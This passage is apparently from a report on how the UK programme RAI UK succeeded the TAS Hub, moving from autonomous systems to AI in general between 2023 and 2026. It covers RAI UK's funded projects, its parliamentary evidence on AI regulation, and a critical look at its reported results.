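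RAI UK worked with the European Trustworthy AI Association on a white paper, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It draws lessons from the TAS programme and from Confiance.ai, a French research programme, about putting trustworthy AI into practice, designing it with its users, and governing it. RAI UK presents the paper as a common British and European position. In the paper, findings from TAS research on autonomous systems became advice about AI in general.

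### The end of the TAS programme

RAI UK did not take over the nodes. The Functionality node in Bristol, like the Security node, was due to finish at the end of April 2024. The node announced this in the University of Bristol's *Showcase our use case*, just before its researchers took their robot swarm to London. Its team thanked its partners and the wider Hub community in a farewell message.

Some people from the nodes took on roles in RAI UK. Radu Calinescu, who had led the Resilience node, joined RAI UK's "AI Champions", a group meant to promote responsible AI in health and social care. Ol'Tunde Ashaolu, a hospital doctor who had presented a robot-assisted triage system with Calinescu at the showcase, also joined the group.

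It is less clear what happened to the Hub's podcast and website. One season of its *Living With AI Podcast* ended with the hope that listeners would return for the next. The Hub was still directing people to its website in March 2024. RAI UK set up a separate website and began its own series of online seminars in December 2023.

The symposium continued after the showcase ended, with a second edition in Austin, the home of Good Systems, from 16 to 18 September 2024. The legal advice survey appeared there. By 2025 RAI UK was promoting a different event, the first UK AI Research Symposium. The Hub's closing date is uncertain. In its first annual report, which has a timeline running to September 2024, RAI UK still called Ramchurn the Hub's director, although the Hub's planned four years would have ended by then.

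## From autonomous systems to AI in general, 2023 to 2026

UKRI had decided that the new programme would cover all kinds of AI, but it left RAI UK to choose which problems to fund. The team first sought people's views between June and October 2023, through open "town hall" meetings in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff and 22 smaller roundtables for researchers, companies, charities and government.

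### The consultation and the first competitions

RAI UK drew three themes from these discussions: how organisations could use AI in ways that give customers and society confidence in it, how to limit the harm AI does while keeping the benefits, and how law and regulation could work across borders. None mentioned robots or any other machine, and most research on AI and society would fit at least one.

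RAI UK's claim that it "co-created" its identity with a wider community is partly true. By its own account, the town halls were popular with academics who wanted to hear how the programme would support researchers, so many of the people it consulted were also possible applicants. Two of the funding competitions opened in July 2023, when only the London meeting had taken place. The consultation could do much more to shape the competition for the large Keystone projects, which did not open until 30 November.

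RAI UK received more than 370 applications in its first year and had 23 research projects by the end of it, about one for every 16 applications. These were 11 international partnerships, seven "impact accelerator" projects to put existing research to use, three Keystone projects, and two "satellite" projects paid for with extra money from UKRI. About one in seven of the partnership proposals succeeded, so the other competitions must have been harder to win. Researchers from 28 British universities took part, with more than 150 partners from outside academia.

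### The three Keystone projects

The Keystone projects started on 1 May 2024 and received about £3.5 million each. Their combined £10.5 million was most of the roughly £15 million that RAI UK awarded in its first year.

Specialists usually audit AI systems. The PHAWM project (Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies) is meant to enable patients, teachers, librarians and others without a technical background to do so as well. Simone Stumpf's team at the University of Glasgow and six other universities is building a "workbench" of software tools and a method that sets out who should carry out an audit, when and how.

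It chose to work in health, media content, cultural heritage and collaborative writing. The health cases include a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital and another that screens children for insecure attachment to their carers. In the writing case, people use generative AI to help write Wikipedia articles about health in languages with little online material.

The team started by finding out what these auditors would need. According to RAI UK's second annual report (2025), 17 patients, teachers and parents attended three-hour workshops on health, where they discussed what information they wanted, defined ways to measure harm and commented on mock-ups. Another 96 people who work in cultural heritage took part in workshops and evaluation sessions. Both groups preferred the word "event" to "harm", because an audit could then record good outcomes as well as bad ones.

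The first version of the workbench was out by October 2025, with open code. The results so far are mostly about what people want from an audit. RAI UK gave no figures on the harder test of whether they find faults that specialists miss, or vice versa.

AdSoLve (Addressing Socio-technical Limitations of LLMs for Medical and Social Computing) tests large language models in medicine and law. Its leader, Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, told UKRI that people were adopting these models "without forethought for repercussion", and noted that British judges may use them to summarise cases. The project continues REGALS's work on legal advice with far more money.

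Liakata's team planned first to build a benchmark, a standard set of tests, with help from doctors, lawyers and other users. It would then try to fix the weaknesses that the tests exposed, for example by improving how models reason about time. Such reasoning matters in medicine because what a symptom means can depend on when it began and what came before it.

RAI UK reported that in a pilot of AdSoLve's toolkit in three NHS trusts, demographic bias in diagnostic AI tools fell by 15% and clinicians' confidence in the tools' outputs rose by 20%. These figures are hard to use because RAI UK did not name the trusts or the tools, or explain how the team measured bias and confidence. In the Hub's terms, the 20% rise shows that clinicians trusted the tools more, but not that the tools were more trustworthy.

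PROBabLE Futures, led by Marion Oswald at Northumbria University, is a four-year project on AI in policing and criminal justice. The systems it studies, such as facial recognition and tools that predict reoffending, are "probabilistic", meaning they give a likelihood rather than a certain answer. The team is concerned that this uncertainty gets lost as the output moves from one part of the justice system to the next. For example, a facial recognition system might report that two images are probably of the same person. If an officer records this as a match, a prosecutor and then a jury may never learn how uncertain it was.

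The researchers study AI that police forces and other agencies already use, and assess the panels meant to scrutinise it. They also planned mock trials with AI output as evidence, to see how people in a courtroom interpret it. By late 2025 they had produced a checklist for police forces, briefings on what went wrong with earlier technologies, and a collection of existing mock trial studies from several countries. Oswald had also privately briefed a House of Lords committee. Muffy Calder, who chairs skills at RAI UK, is on the project's team, another overlap between those running the fund and those receiving it.

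### Counting the change

None of the Keystone projects is about robots or vehicles. The table shows how far this holds for the rest of the programme by comparing the 26 booths at the TAS Hub showcase of March 2024 with RAI UK's first 23 research projects. The strict count includes only entries with a robot, vehicle, drone or swarm in the title or as the main subject. The wider count adds entries that probably or partly involve such machines.

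| | TAS showcase booths | RAI UK projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 26 | 23 |
| Strict count | 10 (38%) | 1 (4%) |
| Wider count | 13 (50%) | 4 (17%) |

The three additions for the Hub are two booths on transport and one on protecting forests. The three for RAI UK are the Good Systems partnership (included for its robot workshop), a project on AI safety in fields such as aerospace and shipping, and DOMINOS, which develops methods that can be used on robots.

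An exhibition and a list of grants are not strictly comparable. Exhibition organisers have a reason to favour things that move, which would raise the Hub's share. But some booths were not research projects (one advertised the skills programme and two were musical performances), and leaving those out would raise the share further. Grants also differ in size, and RAI UK's share would be even smaller if measured by funding, since the Keystone projects took most of the money.

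By the end of 2025, RAI UK listed 28 research projects. One of the five additions, REACT, is probably the project on teams of healthcare robots that came out of the first sandpit. If so, the strict count would be two out of 28.

### Where robots remained

The one project in the strict count is Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public, led by Stuart Reeves at Nottingham with Hannah Pelikan. They filmed ordinary people meeting robots in the street, comparing delivery robots in the UK with driverless shuttles in Sweden. Most research on robots takes place in laboratories, with volunteers who know they are in a study. Reeves and Pelikan wanted to observe "anyone and everyone", including people who had not chosen to deal with a robot but found one in their way. They also looked at the staff who keep the machines running.

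The project aimed to give designers and regulators short, annotated clips of these encounters. RAI UK reported that the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute had cited the findings in a policy document, and presented this as a direct route from research to regulation. But the institute was a partner in the project, so the citation is weak evidence that the work influenced anyone else.

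DOMINOS is more closely linked to the TAS programme. Radu Calinescu, the former Resilience node leader, runs the project in partnership with the University of Toronto. The team's software checks the social, legal and ethical rules that a system has to follow for conflicts. If a patient falls, for instance, a care robot's rule to call for help might conflict with its rule to protect the patient's privacy, so its designers need to know in advance which comes first. The team also studies how a system can keep to its rules when something goes wrong around it. Its test cases include DAISY, the emergency department triage system, and ASPEN, which monitors forests. Both had appeared at the Hub's showcase.

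RAI UK also funded a fellowship for Lars Kunze to turn research on "black boxes" for autonomous systems into a business. Like the flight recorders in aircraft, these devices log what a machine did so that investigators can work out why an accident happened. Kunze's planned online service, PACER, would analyse the logs and try to spot problems before they cause harm.

### AI safety and Parliament

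RAI UK was six months old when the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. RAI UK co-founded the AI Fringe, a series of events around the summit, where companies, charities and academics discussed the benefits of AI as well as its risks. It later joined a similar event linked to the AI summit in Seoul.

Ramchurn was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, in which about 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the risks of advanced AI. RAI UK described his main focus there as "AI Sustainability". His role in this central international review does not mean that his programme did much research on AI safety.

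Little of RAI UK's research is about the most advanced systems. About a third of the first 23 projects deal with generative AI, going by their published descriptions. None is mainly about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) or AI agents built on language models. AEGIS, led by Andrew McStay at Bangor, probably comes closest. It is developing a technical standard for AI that imitates empathy, including general-purpose products sold as companions or assistants.

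In 2020, Ramchurn gave a holiday-booking program as an example of an autonomous system. The example also fits AI agents well, which the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) as software that can make decisions and work independently towards a goal. RAI UK moved away from autonomous systems just as software of this kind was becoming common.

That report came out of an inquiry that MPs and peers began in July 2025. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues from RAI UK called for clear rules on liability when several parties build and use a system. They also wanted specific rules for safety-critical fields such as healthcare and aviation, and wanted discussion of regulation to begin while a system is still being designed. Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025) gave separate evidence from RAI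 UK's Keystone project on policing in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*.

Sarah Kiden, a research fellow at Southampton, then appeared before the committee on 29 October. According to the transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), she said that Britain relies on existing regulators in each sector, and that these regulators lack the skills to regulate AI. She doubted that Britain could simply copy another country, and quoted the American engineer Missy Cummings as saying that it is sometimes good to be second. But she also mentioned reports of people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and said these might be a reason to regulate. CCAIS (2026), a Southampton project on AI for citizens where Kiden also works, reported that she also raised the use of AI in age assessments as a threat to human rights.

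The committee published firmer conclusions on 14 September 2026. It called for immediate action, including an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wanted responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent harm, and criticised the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to their customers. Its position on liability is close to what RAI UK's researchers had asked for. However, the committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, so the similarity does not show that RAI UK changed the committee's views.

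The committee's special adviser, Birmingham law professor Karen Yeung, also led an RAI UK project on building equality law into European technical standards for AI. RAI UK's network therefore supplied both evidence and advice to the inquiry, though Yeung's expertise would have qualified her for the role without that connection.

### Results and plans

Researchers funded by UKRI record their results in an online system called Researchfish. By August 2025, RAI UK's teams had entered 157 publications, 103 collaborations, 432 public or professional engagement activities and 36 influences on policy. These figures are self-reported, and an "influence" can be quite modest. AIPAS, a project on police accountability led from Sheffield Hallam University, turned 12 principles into guidance and an assessment tool for police forces. Five forces were reviewing the guidance in 2025, which is promising but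 does not show that they used it.

RAI UK gave two figures for the further funding its work had attracted. Researchers had recorded £1.9 million in Researchfish, while the programme itself estimated "at least £3 million" from "other research grants and activities". The estimate probably includes funding that nobody had entered in Researchfish, but RAI UK did not list what it counted.

The University of Edinburgh's schools project sent a handbook on teaching about AI to every secondary school in Scotland. The Open University's free courses on AI and law had more than 56,000 views. Public Voices in AI, the satellite project that received £750,000, reviewed over 300 studies of public attitudes and surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. It also passed up to £195,000 to four projects by or with groups such as platform workers and asylum seekers. RAI UK's network of AI Champions in the health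 service had grown to more than 60 people. The numbers of views and members measure reach, but they do not show whether lawyers or hospitals now use AI more carefully.

A broader study suggests that responsible practice is still patchy. In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 AI-related social science projects funded by UKRI and found that concerns such as privacy, transparency and fairness were becoming more visible but remained "unevenly embedded". They proposed that UKRI assess projects against six principles, including anticipation, reflexivity and inclusivity, which are close to the ideas behind the Hub's RRI cards. They did the study for the Innovation Research Caucus, which receives money from one of UKRI's own councils. The study covers social science as a whole and does not evaluate RAI UK, so it cannot show whether responsible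 practice would have been worse without the programme.

One RAI UK project did test the cards in a company. The RAKE team spent four months with Kainos, a software firm, where delivery managers used the cards in their normal work with clients for eight weeks. Kainos planned to build a tool based on the findings, and RAI UK later described a survey of other companies to see whether the approach would work more widely. The programme's list of publications from 2026 includes work on subjects far from driverless cars, such as a study of AI and productivity in adult social care and a review of digital technologies around death and dying.

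For 2026, RAI UK aimed to put more weight on getting AI into use. It wanted to help researchers start companies, support the adoption of AI in the health service through a pilot in one local care system, teach people about AI, and work with the police and defence sectors. It also planned to develop better ways to measure how well AI systems perform. Bashar Nuseibeh, the new research chair, wanted to build on the programme's Collaboration Grants, although RAI UK's report for 2025 does not give their number or value.

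RAI UK's most specific target was for start-ups. Its commercial programme aimed to interest 300 researchers, train 50 of them, support 30 young companies and end with seven that had launched and found funding. In the same report, RAI UK set out no plan for the period after March 2028, when its grant ends.
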